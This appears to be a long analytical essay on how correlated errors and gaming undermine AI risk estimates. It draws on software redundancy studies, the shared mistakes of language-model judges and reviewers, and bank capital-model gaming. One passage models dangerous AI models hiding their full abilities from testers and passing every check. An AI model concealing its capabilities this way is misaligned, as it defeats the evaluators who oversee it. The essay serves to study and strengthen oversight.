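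AI developers could suffer when their mistakes coincide. If five companies overlook the same kind of attack and release their models in the same month, criminals can exploit all five models at once, and the same limited number of security experts have to deal with the results. Those experts have a better chance of keeping up if the companies make different mistakes at different times.

### What learning and gaming would change

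Both the developer example and the insurance simulation leave out learning. The five developers make only one estimate each, and the simulated firms do not correct their risk models after a catastrophe.

Over time, the harm depends on how long each mistake lasts. If a developer's own method contains a mistake for ten years, it spoils ten annual estimates. A mistake in the shared method spoils five estimates a year, so people would have to find it within two years to keep the total to ten. They might, because everyone is studying the same method and one correction fixes all the estimates. But they would have to find it without conflicting estimates, which can warn of a mistake.

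New AI models can also introduce new errors. Suppose each method's errors change completely with each generation of models. With a shared method, the chance that all five developers understate the risk threefold together at least once rises from 21% in one generation to 70% over five. With separate methods, it rises from 0.3% to only 1.6%. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake at some point over the five generations is almost 100% with separate methods and 70% with the shared one. The shared method therefore loses much of its advantage in preventing isolated mistakes, and all five developers are likely to make the same mistake together at some point.

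The developer example's other large omission is deliberate gaming. The example assumes that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, but gaming pushes them down. A little gaming would cancel the benefit of the shared method's accuracy. If developers learned to lower its result by 36% without reducing the risk, each would understate the risk threefold 32% of the time, as often as with its own ungamed method. All five would also do so at the same time.

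Developers can also game separate methods, for instance by method shopping. Suppose gaming lowers the typical estimate threefold under both arrangements. Each developer then has a 50% chance of understating the risk at least threefold under either arrangement, so the shared method's greater accuracy no longer helps. The chance that all five developers do so is 50% with the shared method and 3% with separate ones. The chance that at least one does is 50% with the shared method and 97% with separate ones. If one kind of method is much easier to game than the other, that difference could easily outweigh the difference in accuracy.

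## Whether separate estimates are independent in practice

In the developer example, a shared method raised the chance that all five developers understate a risk by a factor of three from 0.3% to 21%. The 0.3% figure holds only if the developers' errors are independent, which is doubtful if they already take their numbers from the same benchmarks, the same few experts and the same AI tools. In that case, a shared method would remove less independence than its critics expect, and requiring an alternative model would also add less than its supporters expect.

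No published study appears to have measured how correlated the errors in AI risk estimates are. The closest evidence comes from software engineering, where researchers tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s, and from recent studies of language models' mistakes.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes ask several teams to write the same program separately. They run all the versions and accept the majority's answer, a technique called N-version programming. If each version fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together once in a million runs. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways also used two programs in the Gothenburg area, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

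Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same carefully debugged specification and were told not to discuss the project. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

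The 27 programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Having teams at different universities did not prevent programs from failing together. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times, so by chance they should have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Some students, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered only one of the two angles that indicate a line. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed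 gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification. Separate teams of risk analysts could easily share a gap too.

Knight and Leveson's experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had worked outside university for less than a year. However, the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several faults that appeared in other versions. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of describing it inaccurately.

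A second method can be well worth having even if it helps far less than an independent one would. The experiment's published counts imply that a randomly chosen program failed about 700 times in the million tests, while a randomly chosen pair failed together about 13 times. Adding a second program therefore reduced undetected failures at least 54-fold, provided someone acted whenever the two disagreed. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been about 1,900-fold.

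### Hard cases and different methods

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why separate teams fail together. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a given input. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all the inputs, this gives

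P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The probability that the programs fail together is what it would be if their failures were independent, plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. If some inputs are harder than others, that variance is positive and the programs fail together more often than they would under independence, even if the programmers never speak to each other.

The same reasoning applies to risk estimates. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, nine familiar and one new. Any team has a 10% chance of badly understating the risk of each familiar kind and a 70% chance for the new one. For an attack picked at random, a team's chance of a bad mistake is 16%. Two teams would both make one 5.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% if their mistakes were independent. The ratio between these figures grows with the number of teams. All five developers would make the mistake 1.7%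 of the time, about 160 times as often as independence predicts, and nearly always on the new kind of attack.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this to teams that deliberately use different methods, A and B, and so may find different inputs hard:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two.

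The covariance between two teams' errors can be negative. Suppose team A works from incident records and has a 70% chance of missing the new kind of attack. Team B watches volunteers use the AI model on a practice network, so it has only a 10% chance of missing the new attack, but a 70% chance of missing slow attacks that take longer than the trial. On everything else, each has a 10% chance of a bad mistake. Each team still goes wrong 16% of the time, but both go wrong on the same attack only 2.2% of the time, slightly less than the 2.6% expected if their errors were independent.

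Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, admit that software teams may be unlikely to achieve this. They think it is more plausible when people use different techniques to look for faults in a single program, because one technique can target what another tends to miss. Different methods can still be useful when the covariance is positive. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the Eckhardt and Lee result is the worst case.

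Leaving developers free to choose their own methods therefore doesn't guarantee much independence. Five companies that each read the same reports and build a similar scenario chain resemble Eckhardt and Lee's programmers. One company that has to run two models on different kinds of evidence may produce more independent estimates than all five. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that could serve as one of the two, an adaptation of engineering risk assessment that does not start from a list of attack scenarios. Assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, trace how each could lead to harm, and then work backward from possible harms to what would enable them. This could reveal an attack that no scenario list contains, although the same experts might overlook it with both methods.

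### What a second line of evidence adds

Engineers who have to show that a system is safe often rely on two kinds of evidence, such as test results and a mathematical check of the design. Bev Littlewood studied these *two-legged arguments* with Robin Bloomfield and later with David Wright. If one leg fails, the other may still support the claim, but both may rest on the same assumption.

In a hypothetical example, a developer checks 1,000 AI models, 200 of them dangerous, using both a benchmark and a volunteer trial. Both checks assume that the testers can get the model to show its full abilities. For 10% of models they can't, and both checks clear the model whether or not it is dangerous. For the rest, each check clears every safe model and independently misses 10% of the dangerous ones.

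| Evidence | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 38 | 800 | 4.5% |
| Two checks with the same assumption | 22 | 800 | 2.7% |
| Two checks with nothing in common | 7 | 800 | 0.9% |

The second check helps, but the 20 dangerous models that hid their abilities pass both. They would pass any number of further checks of this kind, so the chance that a model which passes is dangerous cannot fall below 2.4%. Work on the assumption behind both checks is more useful than a third check. If the testers failed to uncover the abilities of only 5% of models, two checks would bring that chance down to 1.5%.

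A clean result from a second check can raise the estimated chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose the checks give many false alarms, so that each clears only 30% of safe models when the testers get the model to try. A model that passes one check then has an 11.4% chance of being dangerous, and one that passes both has a 13.1% chance. The chance rises because two clean results are unusual when a model is trying, so they suggest that the testers never got it to try. This is true of 30% of the models that pass one check and 60% of those that pass both.

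### Language models make the same mistakes

Developers can use AI to estimate quantities in a risk model or to review the result. Using models from different companies would make these estimates more independent if the models made different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 language models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known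 connection, gave the same answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Two accurate models often agree because both are right. If they are unrelated and each is right 90% of the time, for instance, both are right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore measured agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. The models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

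*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent opinions nine models from seven families provide. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

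Kohli checked whether the shortfall came from items that people also disagreed about, but such items accounted for only 7% to 14% of it. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation could still hold, because the items that are hard for language models may not be the ones people find hard. The models may also have been right on some ambiguous items where most people were wrong.

These figures give a rough idea of how much independence developers could lose under a shared method. Kohli's 0.39 is a correlation between right-or-wrong marks, which corresponds to about 0.6 on the scale used in the developer example. If the five developers' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the chance of all five understating the risk threefold would be about 8%. That is far more than 0.3% but well below the 21% under the shared method. Judging sentences is very different from estimating cybercrime, so the real correlation could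 be much higher or lower.

Correlations between pairs also can't determine how often three or more models all fail at once, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. For example, three analysts might each be wrong on half the questions, with no correlation between any two of them. They might never all be wrong on the same question, or they might all be wrong on a quarter of the questions. In the second case, exactly one analyst is wrong on each of the remaining questions.

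Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the strongest models of mid-2026, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The count is small, so the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. There was no gap between the predicted and actual rates with two models, but one appeared and widened as Chen added more, so it probably matters less for five developers than for a large panel.

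The form of the question also mattered. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with multiple-choice answers and then without. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without the choices, but none that every model got wrong with them. Risk estimation looks more like the version without choices, because analysts have to come up with the possible kinds of attack themselves.

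Choosing AI reviewers from different companies is a weak safeguard. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often pairs drawn from 15 models both accepted the same false claim. In one set of tests, which read the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the judgments.

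The arithmetic explains why. If two reviewers each accept a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, both accept

p² + r × p(1 − p).

If two reviewers each have a 20% chance of being wrong (p) and their errors have a correlation (r) of 0.36, the chance that both are wrong is 9.8%. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces that chance to 8.2%, while keeping r at 0.36 and lowering p to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Improving reviewers' accuracy can therefore help more than increasing their variety, and a regulator that insists on variety could end up with less accurate reviewers. Chen found something similar: on the harder of two question sets, a majority vote among three models of mixed quality was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the best of the three.

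### What AI risk models already share

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the SaferAI method to nine kinds of cyberattack. All nine risk models take their evidence about AI from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. A misleading score on either one can therefore affect all nine estimates, along with the estimates of any other developer that relies on that benchmark.

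A benchmark's official answer to a question can also be wrong, in which case every model that answers correctly loses the mark. The results look the same as if every model had failed the question, so faulty answers could account for some of the joint failures that Chen and others counted. Scoring software can also introduce shared errors. An early version of Chen's software misread long-winded answers and got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points and the average model's by five. Chen found the fault and marked all the answers again, but if several companies had used the same software, they could all have reported the wrong scores.

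A single faulty task could greatly affect estimates made with the SaferAI method, because the experts base them on only about five tasks. If the hardest task can't be solved because its official answer is wrong, every developer's model will seem to fall short of the most dangerous level.

The field also depends on few people. Three of the eleven people who wrote Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper also worked on the nine cyber models. For those models, four cybersecurity experts helped choose the scenarios, and nine estimated how much AI would help in one of them. Murray and colleagues used language models in place of experts, and had one human expert look through the results for implausible values. They call the results tentative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

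The simulated and human experts gave similar estimates of the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds. For the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, the simulated experts often expected AI to make much less difference than the humans did. Their estimate of the total risk was therefore lower, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. They were also more certain than the humans, especially about the most capable AI. Nobody knows which group is right, since most of these quantities have no recorded answer. But if the humans are closer, every developer that uses simulated experts will understate the risk, most of all for its most dangerous models, and will report uncertainty ranges too narrow to reveal the error.

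Using several simulated experts may not help much. Chen found that errors in repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for errors from different models of similar accuracy. Asking one model to play ten experts might vary its answers more than repeating the question would, but it doesn't give the model new knowledge.

A further problem arises when the expert and the system under assessment are both language models. A model that has never encountered a certain way of attacking a network may be unable to carry it out and also unable to predict that another model could. A newer model might find that attack while an older one, acting as the expert, puts the chance of this at nearly zero. Goel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of bias between similar models. They found that language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes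 like their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Whether they also give such models lower risk estimates remains untested.

### How to measure the dependence

Two methods that are usually right so rarely miss the same danger that counting their joint failures directly would take far too long. Knight and Leveson could run a million tests because they had computers and a reference program. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare. Their argument applies even more to AI catastrophes.

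Predictions about the steps that lead up to a catastrophe are easier to check. A regulator could have every method applied to the same cases, with outcomes that will be known within months, such as how many of ten practice networks a new model will break into, or what share of employees will click on a link in an AI-written email. It would then record how far each prediction was too high or too low, and calculate how often two methods erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

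Measuring the correlation between two methods' errors takes many cases. With 40 predictions from each method and a measured correlation of 0.2, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5. Five methods are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones if the correlation is 0.2, but only 1.7 if it is 0.5. With 400 predictions, the range narrows to between 0.1 and 0.3. Developers would also have to make their predictions before seeing anyone else's, or the comparison would measure copying.

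A record of each model's assumptions can give an estimate of the correlation before any results are in. Suppose two risk models use the same expert panel's figure for the number of attackers, which could easily be wrong by a factor of three. On a base-10 log scale, that is a standard deviation of about 0.5, or a variance of 0.25. The rest of each model's error comes from separate evidence and has a standard deviation of 0.4, or a variance of 0.16. The shared figure then accounts for 0.25/(0.25 + 0.16), or 61%, of the variance in each estimate, so the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.61. Together the models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and using a different panel for one of them would help more than refining any other part. The true correlation could be higher, because people don't write down assumptions they don't know they are making.

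When AI models serve as experts or reviewers, contradictions in their answers can reveal some shared errors even if nobody knows the right answer. A tester could ask two models whether a certain attack would cost the victim more than $20 million, and separately whether it would cost $20 million or less. If both models say yes to both questions, they have both accepted the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues tested models with pairs of opposite claims like these. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. The method misses shared errors when both models are consistently wrong, which is how a well-trained pair is likely to fail.

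Methods that look independent on the steps people can check may still share a mistake on the others. Two risk models might have unrelated errors about break-ins and phishing emails, yet both include the assumption that only one group a year would attempt a catastrophic attack. Tests on a practice network can't check that assumption, so someone has to notice that it appears in both models and find out where the number came from.

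## How banks gamed self-chosen and prescribed methods

In the developer example, a shared method could lose its advantage if developers found it much easier to game than their own methods. Banking offers some evidence on whether they would. Regulators have let banks measure risk with their own models and have also written a complete model into regulation. Researchers could later check both kinds of estimate against whether borrowers repaid or defaulted.

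### German banks and their own models

Until 2007, German banks needed the same capital for almost any unsecured loan to a company, however risky the company was. New international rules then let a bank rate borrowers with its own internal model and hold less capital for the ones it rated as safe. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied the change using the German central bank's records of loans of €1.5 million or more. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted internal models, but these were the largest and made about half of the loans.

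Supervisors had to approve each model, and a bank had to show that it had already used the model for at least three years. Supervisors gave approval for one group of loans at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates. Its other loans were still under the regulators' standard approach, where the estimates had no effect on capital. The bank reported a probability of default for both kinds of loan.

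| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Capital set by the bank's model | Capital set by the standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported probability of default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Estimates that determined capital requirements were about a third too low, while those that did not were somewhat too high. The first group's estimates were too low in all five years, which included a downturn and a recovery, so bad luck with the economy is an unlikely explanation.

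Behn and colleagues calculated that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans. The effect is so large because, under the regulators' formula, a small rise in the probability of default adds far more to required capital for a very safe borrower than for a risky one.

This evidence alone doesn't show gaming, because the two groups of loans might have differed in ways the models missed. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two of the banks at once, where one bank's capital requirement for the loan depended on its estimate and the other's did not. A company's probability of default should not depend on the terms of the loan, so the two banks should have reported similar figures. But the estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that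 did not.

The interest rates are also hard to explain by an honest mistake. Banks charged the same company more when its loan was under the internal model, even though they reported the loan as safer. Behn and colleagues inferred the rates from companies' accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample, and a bank may charge more for reasons other than risk. But the estimates also varied with banks' need for capital. Among loans under internal models, banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities for the same company in the same year. The understatement disappeared among the best-capitalised banks.

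In the quarter of loans with the lowest reported probabilities of default, the average reported probability was 0.06%, but the actual default rate was 0.53%, about nine times as high. In the riskiest quarter, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the reported one. Behn and colleagues see this as a sign of gaming because understating the risk of a safe borrower saves the most capital. However, sorting loans by the reported figure would produce some of this pattern even if every error were honest, because the lowest group would contain a disproportionate share of the borrowers whose risk banks had accidentally underestimated. When Behn and colleagues instead sorted companies by the average of several banks' early estimates, the understatement was only about 7% larger for fairly safe companies than for fairly risky ones. But honest errors alone would have made the reported figures in the riskiest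 quarter too high, and they were too low.

Under the internal model, banks understated defaults in 2009 by 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the rules took effect than on loans made in the year before. In 2010, the difference was about one point. Loans under the standard approach showed no difference between the two years. Banks' default estimates for existing loans hardly changed when those loans moved to the internal model, perhaps because a sudden drop would have alerted supervisors.

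Behn and colleagues suspect that banks left out unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's managers, which a supervisor can't easily check. They do not accuse the banks of fraud. The models could also have failed without anyone intending it, because when several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model tends to win the business, much as the most optimistic developer tends to release first. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think the interest rates show that banks knew about the risk.

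The estimates in both columns of the table came from the banks' own models, so the table doesn't show that the standard approach is better. These models were reasonably accurate when they did not affect capital, although banks had to satisfy supervisors before they could use a model more widely. The estimates were biased when banks had money at stake, and they still have money at stake under a prescribed method.

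### Fifteen banks rating the same borrowers

Large companies often borrow from a group of banks that share one loan. US regulators collect each bank's estimate of the probability that the borrower will default. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) used these estimates to compare 15 very large banks on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

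A spread like this could be honest disagreement, like the disagreement the Basel Committee found when it compared banks' models. Plosser and Santos therefore checked whether the low estimates came from the banks that most needed them, and found that they did. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with an estimated probability of default 0.07 points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with unusually little capital and those with unusually much was about one percentage point.

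A gap of that size affects how much capital a bank needs. On Plosser and Santos's figures, cutting the estimate for a typical loan from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers its risk weight from 90% to 75%. At a capital requirement of 10%, a $100 million loan then needs $7.5 million of capital instead of $9 million.

Plosser and Santos considered several honest reasons why a bank might have both little capital and low risk estimates. Incompetence would cause errors in both directions, not a consistent lean. A bank's estimates also fell relative to its peers' when its capital ratio fell, so the pattern was not just a matter of bold banks holding little capital and sincerely seeing little danger. The link with capital was, if anything, stronger for banks that had just arranged a loan. These banks had other reasons to take part, such as fees and their relationship with the borrower, which counts against the explanation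 that banks joined only loans whose risk they thought others had overestimated.

The link was weaker for publicly traded companies, about which outsiders know more. Plosser and Santos also found that when a bank had little capital, its estimates explained less of the interest rates it charged. This suggests that these banks set their rates using information they left out of their estimates.

Their comparison contains no data on defaults, so it shows that some banks reported less risk than others, but not which of them were right. If all 15 had lowered their estimates by the same amount, the median would have fallen too and no bank would have stood out. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital, although they had reason to develop models that would be favourable later.

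The two studies differ on where gaming is worst. Plosser and Santos found the strongest link with capital among risky borrowers, while Behn and colleagues found the greatest understatement among safe ones. Both explain their result by the same curve in the regulators' formula. Behn and colleagues argue that banks are tempted to understate the risk of safe borrowers because a small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos argue that a bank has to cut the estimate for a risky borrower further to save the same amount. Because the curve has been used to explain opposite results, it gives little support to either. Part of the conflict may arise because one study measured understatement as a ratio and the other in percentage points. The effect of having little capital is better evidence, since it appears in both countries.

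### The test prescribed for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are US companies that buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them for investors. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of mortgages. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to set a capital requirement using a stress test. OFHEO published the test in 2001 in a regulation called *Risk-Based Capital*, which took up 146 pages of the Federal Register.

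This was about as fully prescribed as a method can be. The law required that anyone with the data be able to run the test, so OFHEO published all of its equations and numbers. In a 2002 paper in the series *Fannie Mae Papers*, three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded that a company meeting the standard would have an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the two companies' business. Three features mattered most:

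- The equations for predicting defaults used facts such as the age of a loan and its size relative to the value of the home. OFHEO estimated them from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them.
- The imaginary housing slump copied the path of prices in Texas and neighbouring states after 1984. Prices rose slightly for two and a half years, the period when new loans are increasingly likely to fail, before falling 11% from their peak. In the real slump, US prices fell almost 18%.
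- The test covered only loans that the companies already had. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them.

Frame and colleagues gave the equations the actual later house prices and interest rates, so that any remaining error came from the equations. The equations predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default in the two years after the end of 2007, but about 2% did. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and eventually put in $187.5 billion.

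### How much was ageing and how much was gaming

To see what maintenance would have achieved, Frame and colleagues re-estimated the equations every quarter, using only data that would have been available at the time. They then produced a third version that added borrowers' credit scores, whether they had documented their income, local unemployment, and house prices by county. The table shows how much capital each version would have required for these loans, as a share of their value. The legal minimum was 0.45%.

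| Version of the test | Capital required when the government took over | First above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with extra information | 3.7% | Near the end of 2007 |

Re-estimating the equations alone removed about half of the error in predicted defaults after 2006. The old equations treated a loan for more than 90% of a home's value as about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the ratio in the data was 16. The slump scenario also mattered. With the actual fall in house prices and the extra information, the test would have required 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover.

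All of that is ageing or poor design, whereas gaming would have meant buying loans that were risky in ways the published equations could not measure, such as loans to people with bad credit records. In an earlier draft, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), Frame and colleagues wrote that publication had allowed the companies to do this and "to successfully manage to the stress test". In the 2015 version, they wrote only that the arrangement would have allowed it.

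The later wording fits their evidence better. The tenth-percentile credit score on new loans fell modestly, from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007. The share of loans without full documentation was around 10% in early 2005 and grew modestly after that. If the companies had been taking on many risks that the equations left out, adding these two measures should have improved the predictions substantially, but it made no significant difference. The additions that helped most were unemployment and county house prices, which the companies did not control.

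They also had little reason to game the test, because a lower result would not have reduced the capital they had to hold. A separate legal minimum, a fixed percentage of their business, always required more capital than the test did. Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2% from 2003 to 2007, while its legal minimum was between 3% and 4.5%.

Neglect therefore explains much more of the failure than tuning does, but Frame and colleagues did not measure tuning directly, and re-estimation can hide it. If the companies knew that the test treated all loans for more than 90% of a home's value alike, and bought the riskiest of them for that reason, the re-estimated equations would pick up the extra defaults. The improvement would then look like the result of updating old equations.

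The neglect may also have been partly due to the two companies' political influence, which would have let them keep a lenient method without having to game it. They spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget each year. Frame and colleagues think its staff would have been reluctant to make changes that hurt the companies.

The case only indirectly supports opponents of publishing the Federal Reserve's models. OFHEO had published the equations in a regulation, so it had to propose each change and invite comments. This made the equations awkward to change, which probably did more damage than the companies' knowledge of them.

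### Ratings of mortgage securities

Credit ratings let companies combine both kinds of gaming. An issuer pools home loans and sells investors slices of the repayments, and a rating agency uses a model to judge how safe each slice is. An issuer that understands the model can fill the pool with loans that the model rates as safer than they are, which is tuning. It can also take the pool to whichever agency gives the best rating, which is method shopping.

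Plosser and Santos cite research by Uday Rajan and colleagues, who found that incentives had distorted risk estimates in the market for securitised mortgages. It mattered whether information was hard, like a credit score, or soft, like a lender's impression of the borrower. Behn and colleagues, one of whom took part in that research, conclude from it that risk depends on how the people involved behave, so regulators may find risk nearly impossible to track. The research makes tuning plausible, because a lender that sells its loans has little reason to care about information the buyer's model can't use. It does not show how much of an over-generous rating came from tuning, from shopping between agencies, and from the agencies' wish to please the issuers who paid them.

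### Where an inspector can look

A bank that chooses its own method can game an estimate by changing a lot of figures slightly. Many of the German banks had more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters. If an estimate is the product of ten figures and a bank understates each by 3%, no single figure would look wrong, but the result would fall by 26%, about as much as Behn and colleagues found.

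Supervisors can't quickly detect this from results either. Suppose a bank reports a 0.38% probability of default, the median in the German data, when the true figure is 0.5%. With 1,000 loans, it would expect 3.8 defaults in a year and get about five. A bank whose estimate was correct would have five or more defaults in one year out of three, so a supervisor could not conclude that the estimate was too low. With 50,000 loans, the bank would expect 190 defaults and get about 250, a difference very unlikely to be chance. Behn and colleagues could see the pattern because they had the loans of all 45 banks over five years. The supervisors checked hundreds of models one at a time and did not have the interest rates.

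Under a prescribed method, an inspector knows where to start looking for gaming, because a firm can tune only to what the published formula counts and what it leaves out. OFHEO, for example, could have plotted the credit scores of new loans every quarter, as Frame and colleagues later did. A fault in the formula can also be corrected for every firm at once. OFHEO (2008) announced that its equations had been recording profits instead of losses on some foreclosed mortgages. The error had significantly reduced the capital both companies needed, and a single amendment corrected it for both.

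But that amendment came in June 2008, nearly six years after the test took effect and three months before the companies failed. A fault that anyone can look for may remain for years if nobody has the job of looking, or if the people who notice it benefit from it.

Tuning to a fixed formula can also do more harm than understating risk, because it may change which loans a bank makes. A bank that understates a loan's risk holds too little capital against it, but the loan is the same. When the old rules required equal capital for all company loans, critics pointed out that a bank could earn more by lending to riskier companies without holding more capital. The US banks that became more exposed to risks the Federal Reserve's stress tests didn't cover may have been doing something similar.

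The evidence that firms game methods they choose themselves is therefore much firmer than the evidence that they game prescribed ones, but this doesn't show that prescribed methods are gamed less. The German and American studies covered dozens of banks with a clear reason to report low figures. The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test applied to only two companies and never determined how much capital they needed. Its predictions were also less accurate, with defaults four to five times the predicted level, compared with about one and a half times for the German banks. The record supports only the narrower claim that gaming is easier to look for under a prescribed method, which helps only if someone looks and has the power to change the method.

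German banks also used a mixture of the two. In a simpler version of the internal-model rules, regulators set the loss a bank should assume after a default, and the bank estimated only the probability of default. In the advanced version, banks estimated both. Loans under the advanced version had lower risk weights but higher losses, which suggests that more freedom led to more gaming. Yet in the last three of the five years, banks understated the probability of default more under the simpler version, where it was the only figure they could understate. Most of these differences were too uncertain to confirm once Behn and colleagues controlled for the bank and the borrower. If they are real, fixing some of the inputs shifts part of the gaming to the inputs banks still estimate. In the ransom example, a regulator that prescribed 200 attempts and $20 million of damage would only have to check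 the 1.5% chance of success, but it should expect developers to put all their effort into lowering that figure.

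## Gaming of shared measures in AI

Risk indicators, such as test scores, are likely to be the easiest inputs for AI developers to game, because developers usually run the tests themselves. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly debated an indicator that every developer might share, including how easily a developer could manipulate it.

### The perplexity proposal

The proposed measure was *perplexity*, which describes how well a language model predicts text it has not seen before. Developers *pretrain* a model by having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. They then test it on new text and record the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next. The *pretraining loss* is the average of −ln p, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives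 the right token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its models' losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measures these losses on some of its internal code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. These steps look small because the scale is logarithmic. At a loss of 0.99, a model typically gives the right token a probability of 37%, compared with 47% at 0.76 and 50% at 0.69.

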